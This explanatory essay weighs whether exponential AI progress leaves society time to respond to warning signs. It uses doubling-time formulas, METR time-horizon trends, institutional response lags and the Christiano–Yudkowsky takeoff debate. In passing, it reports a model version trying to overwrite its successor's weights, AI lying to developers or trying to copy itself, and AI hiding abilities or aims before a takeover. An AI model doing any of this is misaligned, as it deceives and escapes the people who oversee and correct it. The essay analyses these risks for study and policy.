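# Does exponential progress in AI leave society time to respond to warning signs?

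## Growth, warning signs and the time to respond

On several measures, the abilities of AI systems have grown by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether such growth leaves society time to respond to warning signs. Suppose that a warning sign appears today, such as a new model deceiving the engineers who are testing it. Whether society can respond in time depends on how long is left before nothing anyone does can help, and on how long companies and governments need to act. Both times can be estimated, and comparing them takes only a few definitions and a line of algebra.

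A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. *Exponential growth and doubling time*, from the US science teachers' association NSTA, gives the example of a city that grows from 100,000 to 200,000 people in ten years. If its growth stays exponential, it reaches 400,000 people after another ten years and 800,000 ten years after that. The third decade adds four times as many people as the first, although the percentage growth rate is the same.

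The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) used an old French riddle to show why exponential growth leaves little time to react. A water lily doubles in size each day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond. It reaches that point on day 29, which leaves the owner one day to act.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers describe it by how long it takes and how smooth it is, which can vary independently. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), notes that a very fast takeoff may still follow a predictable curve, while a slow one may contain surprising jumps. Writers also define the speeds differently. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "slow" if it takes decades or centuries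 and "fast" if it takes minutes to days, with months or years in between. CeSIA counts months or years as slow. The claim that a slow takeoff gives society time to adapt is therefore much stronger under CeSIA's definition than under Bostrom's.

A warning sign is any observation that should raise one's estimate of a coming danger, whether or not it involved harm. A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that people notice and that shows a larger danger to some who did not yet accept it. *Will there be warning shots?* describes one warning sign, in which a version of OpenAI's model o1 tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The piece is part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Specialists took note, but humanity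 at large responded to this and similar cases with what the piece calls "a collective shrug", so for most people they were not warning shots.

The response window is the time between a warning sign and the point after which action no longer helps. This point of no return may come well before any catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, describes a case in which a developer still has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the risk. An AI might need years after that to take control of the world, but it would already be too late to prevent this. Kokotajlo adds that influence over the outcome may decline gradually over several years rather than disappear on a single day.

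The deadline for an effective response also depends on the action. Limits on the sale of advanced chips help only before the chips are sold, whereas cutting power to a data center may help later, as long as no copy of the model runs elsewhere. One of the criteria for a useful warning shot in the essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is that it happens while effective prevention is still possible. A severe pandemic that someone created with the help of AI might fail that test, because it could absorb society's attention while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

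### How long a sign leaves

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every d months. Let L be the level at which action no longer helps, or the dangerous level for short, and let a warning sign appear when capability stands at a fraction f of L. After t months, capability has grown to f × L × 2^(t/d). It reaches L when 2^(t/d) equals 1/f. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides and multiplying by d gives the time that is left:

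response window = d × log₂(1/f)

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain, and d is the number of months that each one takes.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a bacterial colony that doubles every hour in a petri dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible to the naked eye, then only hours to cover the dish. Suppose someone first notices it when it covers a thousandth of the dish. Ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024, so about ten hours remain. If the colony took 36 hours to reach that size, it fills the dish at hour 46, and nearly four-fifths of that time had passed before anyone noticed it.

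Now take numbers closer to those of AI. A sign appears at one eighth of the dangerous level, which leaves three doublings. If capability doubles every 4 months, the window is 12 months; if it doubles every 8 months, the window is 24. The same calculation for earlier and later signs gives these windows:

| Capability when the sign appears, as a share of the dangerous level | Window if d is 4 months | Window if d is 8 months |
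|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1/8 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1/64 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1/1,000 | about 40 months | about 80 months |

These doubling times are close to measured ones. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI system on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several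 times faster than a person would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubles every 196 days when the trend is fitted to models since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A warning sign at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings away, would leave about 19 months to respond on the trend since 2019 and about 9 months on the trend since 2024.

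The formula does not include the date when AI becomes dangerous. A sign at one eighth of the dangerous level leaves three doublings, whether AI reaches that level in 2028 or in 2045. A later date gives people more time to prepare before the sign, but no more time to respond after it, unless the date is later because the doubling time, d, is longer. The formula also assumes that d is constant. If growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the window is shorter than the formula gives.

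Much more depends on how early the sign comes. With a doubling time of 4 months, a sign at half the dangerous level leaves 4 months, and a sign at one sixty-fourth leaves two years. But each additional doubling time of warning requires observers to recognise the danger at half the previous level, so a thousandfold improvement in the sensitivity of their instruments adds only about ten doubling times. The earliest signs also come from the weakest systems, which makes them the easiest to dismiss.

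The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows f, because nobody knows the dangerous level. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough, or that reaching that level might take an entirely new design and a decade of research. Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 16 hours. If the dangerous level is a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, then at a doubling time of 4 months the window is about 14 months. If it is a working year of 2,000 hours, the window is about 28 months. No experiment has yet established which figure to use, or whether a time horizon is the right measure of danger at all. A smooth measure can also hide abrupt effects, much as adding a little uranium can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

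The same resource repeats a saying that people can react to exponential change only too early or too late. This is mathematically wrong, because anyone who knew d, f and how long a response takes could calculate when to start. But it fairly describes people who have to guess f, and they have to choose which mistake they would rather make.

### How long a response takes

Response time is the time institutions need to notice a warning sign, agree on what it means, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Macmillan's *Implementing Fiscal Policy*, a textbook section on taxes and public spending, divides government delays in much the same way: an information lag, while officials wait for economic data; a recognition lag, while they make sure that a downturn is real; a decision lag; and an implementation lag. Most of the data arrive at least three months late. That delay is a minor problem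 when an economy grows by a few percent a year, but before discussion starts, a technology that doubles every 4 months would already have gone through three-quarters of a doubling.

Noticing a problem can take longer than responding to it. *The 7-1-7 target*, from Resolve to Save Lives, sets countries the goal of detecting a disease outbreak within 7 days, notifying the public health authorities within 1 more and completing the early steps of a response within another 7. Mohammed Lamorde (2023) applied this target to the 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a close relative of Ebola virus, in the Ugandan district of Mubende. The outbreak began on 5 August. Health workers detected it on 17 September and notified the authorities the same day, and the early response was complete on 26 September. Detection took 43 days by these dates (Lamorde's slides give 46) and the remaining steps took 9, so doubling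 the speed of the response alone would have saved less than a week.

Evaluating AI also involves delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes the results long after it started, and skips some releases because it lacks staff. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its measurements are therefore least accurate for the most capable systems, which are nearest to the dangerous level.

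Agreement should be listed as a separate stage because people can look at the same observation for years and draw different conclusions. *Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004), a study of how economic growth strains the environment, notes that many years often pass between when a problem is first seen and when all the important players agree on a common plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework meant to shorten this stage for AI by tracking warning shots and explaining them to policymakers before the point of no return.

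With the four parts in hand, the test is short. Society has time to respond if

d × log₂(1/f) > time to notice + time to agree + time to decide + time to carry out

Suppose society needs 1 month to notice a warning sign, 6 to agree on what it means, 3 to decide on a response and 6 to carry it out, or 16 months in all. These figures are only illustrative, but they are not excessive for a new law. If the sign appears when capability is at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain. The response is finished with 8 months to spare if capability doubles every 8 months, but 4 months too late if it doubles every 4.

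Reversing the test shows how late a warning sign can come and still be useful. If society takes R months to respond and capability doubles every d months, the sign must come before capability reaches 2^(−R/d) of the dangerous level. With a response time of 16 months, that fraction is one quarter when capability doubles every 8 months and one sixteenth when it doubles every 4. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, so with faster growth the same institutions need signs at much lower levels of capability.

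However, an early measure can slow progress and leave more time for the rest of the response. If a measure raises d from 4 to 8 months when capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level, the two remaining doublings take 16 months instead of 8. Governments can also shorten the response time by doing much of the deciding before any sign appears, for example by drafting a law and naming the official who may invoke it.

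*Limits to Growth* describes the same structure in general terms. A growing system overshoots a limit when there is a delay or mistake in seeing the limit or responding to it. For example, a driver who relies on a passenger to report a red light, or whose brakes take two minutes to work, does not stop in time. Most overshoots do little harm, because the damage heals and people learn from it. In the book, the worst case, collapse, happens only in systems where responses are delayed and the damage is irreversible. A late response to AI would also matter most if the damage were irreversible. If society could recover from passing the dangerous level, it could respond too late a few times and improve.

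Some people think gradual progress gives society time to respond, as CeSIA says of a slow takeoff. They expect each doubling to take long enough for developers to find and fix faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Others think clear warning will come too late or never. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI may show no unambiguously alarming behavior while it is still too weak to be dangerous. People who want to secure time in advance point to how slowly institutions act. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts the "lightning pace" of AI with the slow pace of legislation and wants the world to set its "slow and rickety policy apparatus" in motion now, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

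## The view that gradual progress gives society time

The best-known argument that AI will change the world gradually is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

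According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The definition excludes only a jump from ordinary growth straight to an economy that doubles in a year.

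Such jumps are rare. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. This favors Christiano's view, although estimates of output for those millennia are rough. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defines it, at about 30%.

Despite the name, Christiano expects a "slow takeoff" to bring large effects from AI sooner, because weak systems will already be transforming the economy when the most powerful ones arrive. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today, and that the effects come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. He is right about the dates, but the time society has to respond depends on the interval between the visible effects and the danger, which Christiano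 claims is long.

Christiano also expects that by then "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replies that Covid alarmed the world, in its own way, yet the US drug regulator kept to its slow pace and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their supply. Large and visible effects may get people's attention without producing the response that specialists hoped for.

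### Why a weaker system should come first

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions of things are easier to build. He adds that the slightly worse AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. He argues that if a company can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. Society would then see powerful AI at work, and see some of it go wrong, before having to deal with anything stronger.

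Yudkowsky grants that a weaker predecessor always exists but denies that it must have had a comparable effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency had a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin, and that chimpanzees, whose brains have most of what human brains have, made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each neutron releases k new neutrons on average, so that one neutron becomes kⁿ after n generations. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001, even though the two piles of uranium are almost identical. AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, above which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or possibly an hour, before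 an excellent one.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers, however, are trying to make every system as useful as they can, so he expects them to find any valuable general ability early, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

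Yudkowsky's examples refute a general rule that similar designs have similar effects, but they do not show that AI development contains a threshold where a small design change has a large effect. In the 2021 debate, Christiano forecast "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". METR's measurements on software tasks have doubled repeatedly, which looks more like his forecast than like a single leap.

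But even on Christiano's view, society might not have much time once AI speeds up AI research. He expects that when AI first matches people's output in a field, its impact will take roughly a year to double, rather than weeks. After AI has doubled the speed of AI research, he suggests, the next doubling might take 6 months and the one after that 3. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on). Real limits would interrupt the series at some point, but 12 months is still less than the 16 months that the illustrative response took above. A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense can therefore still be too fast for a legislature to respond in time.

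### Danger before growth

The definition has another difficulty. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return could easily pass before world output starts to grow faster. Advances in AI would cause both, but there is no reason to assume that the same abilities would cause each or that the delays would be equal.

Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and replacing workers with AI that costs less than they do. Gaining political influence may require less. A single very capable system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with goals that its makers did not intend might not even need that much influence. It would only have to persuade the authorities that the method used to make it safe had worked, which many respected people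 would probably be saying already.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and growth became much faster only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which is loose because the conquests took centuries and their victims knew about them without economic statistics. It does show that power can change hands long before output departs from its trend.

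Christiano was not convinced. According to Kokotajlo, he still expects growth to accelerate first, because companies will develop AI products far faster than they developed earlier technologies and can use them in the months or years before much better versions exist.

The disagreement affects how to interpret today's growth figures. People have told Kokotajlo that anyone who gives a 50% chance to transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to 8% world economic growth by 2025. The world economy grew far more slowly than that in 2025. Those who share Christiano's expectations should conclude that transformative AI is further off, or that the takeoff will be faster than they expected. On Kokotajlo's view, the lack of such growth is weak evidence for either conclusion.

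He would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures come first, many people are worried, and several projects are close to the front. In one of his scenarios, all of these conditions hold with no visible effect on economic output, because products take years to spread. His argument is therefore a reason not to wait for economic data, but it does not settle whether other signs would appear in time.

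### Starting early and releasing step by step

OpenAI has based its strategy on a gradual takeoff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come soon and then improve slowly. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind the strategy, mostly from Altman's public statements, without fully accepting it.

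On this view, a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one because companies and governments have time to learn how systems fail, no new model is so far ahead of the last that existing safeguards stop working, and developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky doubts this because he expects that operators who noticed a weak system avoiding detection would not know how to correct it, and that if they stopped, somebody else would go ahead.

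The essay grants that, with the same takeoff, a later start would be better because it would leave more time beforehand. OpenAI's case therefore depends on an early start making a gradual takeoff more likely. Waiting may create a compute overhang, which is computing power that developers could use to train AI but have not. If they hold back for years while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, one very large training run could then produce a sudden jump. A developer that always trains at the largest scale it can afford leaves less room for such a jump. There were also few leading developers when the essay appeared, all Western and most openly concerned about risk, so agreement among them looked easier then than it might be later.

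Starting early gives up time before the takeoff to gain time during it. During a takeoff, researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and regulators can respond to products that exist. One reader of the essay guessed that six months of delay now would mean three fewer months during the takeoff. At that rate, starting early is worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during the takeoff was worth ten months before it.

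The same reasoning supports releasing models step by step. If one company keeps a model to itself, another will probably release something similar later, and the public then faces a bigger jump. With each release, developers also learn how a system fails while the failures are still small, and people get practice living with AI.

The last part of the case is that the time gained would be enough. On this view, leading developers would slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous ability, and AI assistants would do much of the remaining safety research, leaving people only to check it. The essay describes this part of the case as the least well understood. This part assumes that competitors would agree on what a test result meant and act on it.

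The weakest step in the argument is the claim that moving faster now makes progress slower later. This requires the supply of chips not to depend on how useful AI already is, but it almost certainly does, because revenue from early systems pays for more chips. In 2021, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware. He expected useful AI to push such spending into the trillions and to expand chip manufacturing enormously. A company that starts early may therefore use up the existing computing power but also help fund a larger supply.

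Progress has not slowed so far. Although companies have released one model after another, METR's doubling time on the trend since 2024 is less than half that on the trend since 2019. A long pause might have ended in something worse, but this can't be tested. But as one critic of the essay put it, "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'", because the speed depends mainly on the technology.

### Limits of computing power, data and algorithms

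Some people expect society to have more time because no exponential growth lasts. Bacteria, for example, stop multiplying when they reach the edge of the dish. AI progress needs computing power, data and better algorithms, and any of these could run short. Chip makers cannot shrink transistors forever. Developers have already trained models on a large share of the good text that people have written, and unwritten knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time. Algorithms often improve most early on. The big advance in methods for sorting lists, for example, came in the 1950s, and later ones were small.

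A shortage of new ideas may also limit progress, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) by Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that tests AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but the same basic design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more.

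How much time a limit adds depends on where it lies. Growth toward a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. On this curve, the level reached divided by the distance left to the ceiling doubles every d months, where d is the doubling time at the start. If the ceiling is c times the dangerous level, and a warning sign appears at a fraction f of the dangerous level, then

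response window = d × [log₂(1/f) + log₂((c − f)/(c − 1))]

The first logarithm is the number of doublings that would remain without a ceiling, and the second is what the ceiling adds. If a warning sign appears at one eighth of the dangerous level and the doubling time is 4 months, 12 months remain without a ceiling. A ceiling at ten times the dangerous level adds about two weeks, one at twice the dangerous level adds between three and four months, and one 10% above the dangerous level adds 13 months. If the ceiling is below the dangerous level, AI never reaches that level.

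A limit on AI's ability helps a great deal if it lies below the dangerous level or just above it, and very little otherwise. Those who expect a low ceiling think that AI trained on human knowledge will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all of it. There are reasons to doubt this. People learn from far less data than current models do, which means that much better algorithms must be possible, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, which is extremely slow compared with a chip. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, given little more than the rules. Most of the world is much harder to simulate than chess, which may slow AI down in other fields, but that is a reason to expect a longer doubling time rather than a low ceiling.

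### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument does not depend on a ceiling. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Someone has to invent a method, turn it into a product, persuade people to use it and then reorganise work around it, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can go. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

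The need for safety also slows AI development. AlphaZero could improve through self-play in hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning took place on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. Adoption figures may also overstate how fast generative AI has spread. About 40% of US adults adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, and these figures do not count hours of use.

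Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it, so society has many chances to intervene even if capabilities advance quickly. They do not count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

Slow adoption would give society decades to respond if AI can't become dangerous until it is widely adopted. Yudkowsky agrees that adoption will be slow, because he expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doing much for the economy, but he doesn't conclude that this gives society time. He expects economic output to stay on trend until a system in some research project becomes powerful enough to ignore the regulations. Kokotajlo's expensive political adviser is a similar case. A hospital's slow purchasing department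 delays the use of AI in medicine, but it doesn't limit what a developer's most capable model can do on the developer's own computers. Slow adoption also delays defensive uses of AI, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in old software.

Slow adoption also fits badly with Christiano's argument. Both are reasons to expect that society will have time, but they can't be combined. Christiano's argument requires businesses to adopt imperfect AI fast enough to double world output in four years, because that growth is how the world would notice what was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, which is too slow to produce that warning. If adoption takes only a few years, society won't have the decades they expect.

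The two men have since become more open to an exception. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out the research that makes AI better, would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. He gives recursive self-improvement as an example, though not one that worries him much.

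In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a new research organisation that will study what holds back AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while people and organisations remain the bottleneck. They also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement regularly, to get early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. If that gap closed, the discontinuity that Narayanan allows for would be nearer. Their main reason for expecting AI's effects to take decades would still hold, because it rests on how slowly people and organisations change, not on any limit to what AI can do. The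 2025 guide concedes that if its view of AI is mistaken, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

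## The view that clear warning comes too late or never

Yudkowsky and Soares think a discontinuity of the kind Narayanan allows for is fairly likely, but that is only one of their reasons for not relying on warnings. They think it is hard to predict whether a warning shot will come, and they advise against counting on one. The view goes back to 2017, when Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nothing short of AGI itself would bring general agreement that AGI was near.

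### No fire alarm

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it. The students in groups all tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but people can still argue about whether the smoke means there is a fire.

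He expects every sign of AGI to be open to dispute in the same way. When the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned less about progress in AI than about chess, which turned out to need little general ability. Even the inventors of a technology often can't tell how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was still half a century off, but the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and he did it himself in 1942. AI researchers who say AGI is far off often explain that they don't know how to build it and that their own work is still difficult, but for most of them both will remain true until somebody has built it.

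Yudkowsky's forecast has partly held up. He imagined skeptics near the end protesting that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now can, and experts still disagree as widely as he and Narayanan do. But he also thought it would become acceptable to say that AGI might be ten years off only after blatant signs, very soon before the end. *Import AI 431* (Jack Clark, 2025) describes a call in which Clark told Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder, that he was worried Amodei kept being right, and Amodei replied that very little time was left. If people in such positions can publish this, either the end is very near or the social barrier to saying such things was weaker than Yudkowsky thought.

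Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts doubts that people need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks concern about most dangers grows in steps, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first, which makes it easier for others. Fear of looking foolish slows the process but doesn't stop it. Grace's account fits Clark's openness better than Yudkowsky's does. It is less reassuring about timing, and Grace says the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. If capability doubles every 4 months, it will double nine times while a society takes three years to become convinced.

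### Threshold effects

In Yudkowsky's uranium example, a tiny change in k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, turns a dying reaction into a runaway one, but the reaction can still give warning beforehand. Below the threshold of k = 1, one neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, including itself. That is 10 neutrons if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. Physicists who add uranium a little at a time can measure the growing total and work out where the threshold lies.

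AI research might allow a similar measurement. Here k would be the number of further improvements that AI makes as a result of each improvement to it. As k approached 1, each advance by human researchers would set off a longer series of further advances, and developers could see the threshold coming. They would not get this warning if a single discovery moved k from 0.5 to 1.2.

Much therefore depends on the size of the steps. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects small ones, because AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do and will get better at it gradually. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to expect a large one. General intelligence may need many abilities at once, and AI may already be strong in most of them but held back by a weakness such as poor long-term memory. Supplying the missing ability would then make all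 the others much more useful. The first AI to have them all might also be far above human level in those it acquired early.

The comparison with chimpanzees is evidence that such a step has happened at least once. The human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, and it evolved to that size gradually. The comparison applies to AI only if AI still lacks whatever made the difference in humans. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI may already have it, since language and science transformed human life and AI systems had some of both from the start. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* goes further and attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution.

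Size alone has not produced a comparable leap in AI. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. An unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion, which is 1,200 times as many, or roughly five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved greatly, but none surpassed all its competitors by as much as humans surpassed the other primates. The comparison is rough because parameters are not equivalent to brain tissue, and the next increase could still produce such a leap.

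Later evidence also favors Christiano on this point. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, found no sharp gain in capability by spring 2026, although developers were already using AI heavily in their research. It judged Christiano's 2022 predictions more accurate than Yudkowsky's. However, Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff. According to a reader's comment on the reappraisal, he now puts the chance of a slow takeoff, as he defines it, at only 40%.

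Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI will kill everyone if it keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether this happens quickly or slowly. In *More Was Possible*, a review of their book, Clara Collier objected that everything in it depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the core arguments work without one. The reply is right about the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, which doesn't depend on whether the progress leading to one takes a month or ten years. But speed affects how many weaker systems people can study first and how long they have to act on what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, since they give the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act soon.

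### Danger that does not scale down

Even steady progress might not bring a steady increase in harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. To take over the world, an AI would have to overcome everyone who resisted, and one that couldn't might do no visible damage.

A reader of the 2026 reappraisal illustrated the same idea with an example in which capability is now 50 units below the level at which AI becomes dangerous and rises by one unit a month. If the danger is zero below that level and climbs steadily above it, no harm would be recorded for 50 months, so people who waited for harm would have no advance notice. They would have had 50 months' notice if they had measured capability and known the danger level.

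This argument applies to takeover, but some other harms from AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks, can get worse gradually as AI improves. The argument also covers only warnings that come from actual damage. An AI can lie to its developers or try to copy itself long before it could get away with it, and observers can learn from the attempt even if it hurts nobody.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people get used to such attempts. *The Lemoine Effect*, another of the resources for their book, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It describes a pattern in which the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early and others rightly dismiss it. It is then hard for anyone to raise the alarm again, even though the technology has improved. In science fiction, an AI's claim to have feelings is a clear threshold.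 Real chatbots made that claim while imitating human text, and companies responded by instructing them not to.

One case illustrates this effect but doesn't show how common it is. On Grace's account, an early alarm should instead make the next one easier to raise. Which of these happens may depend on whether the first alarm was accurate. A claim that turns out to be wrong discredits later ones, but an accurate report of a harmless escape attempt gives people something to compare with the next attempt.

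### Disasters from weaker systems

An AI that could defeat humanity would have no reason to reveal itself before it was ready, and once it was ready nobody could stop it. So any AI disaster that humanity survives will almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies responding that they must hurry to build better AI for defense. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might add that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

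Engineers can still learn from a weaker system's failure if stronger systems would fail for the same reason, but they have to find that reason. In 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA could trace the fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

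Christiano agrees that developers must get the first system capable of takeover right on the first try. But he thinks they can learn beforehand, because researchers can reproduce failures in small models and study deception before it becomes dangerous. He is more worried that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He also accepts that there may be no clear warning, and that an AI takeover could be abrupt.

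He does doubt that capable systems would hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity, because training constantly rewards impressive results and so should weed out a system that holds back. This argument doesn't address hidden aims, since a system could do excellent work on every task and still intend to act differently once it was strong enough.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued that even a disaster that taught the right lesson might change little. He pointed to governments' failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19, even though only a few researchers have a stake in that work. He expected governments to find AI much harder to deal with, because enormous commercial interests favor rapid progress.

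Readers replied with cases of governments acting well, such as the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. How much better depends on what they need to do, since a short halt to the largest training runs requires much less of them than a permanent worldwide ban.

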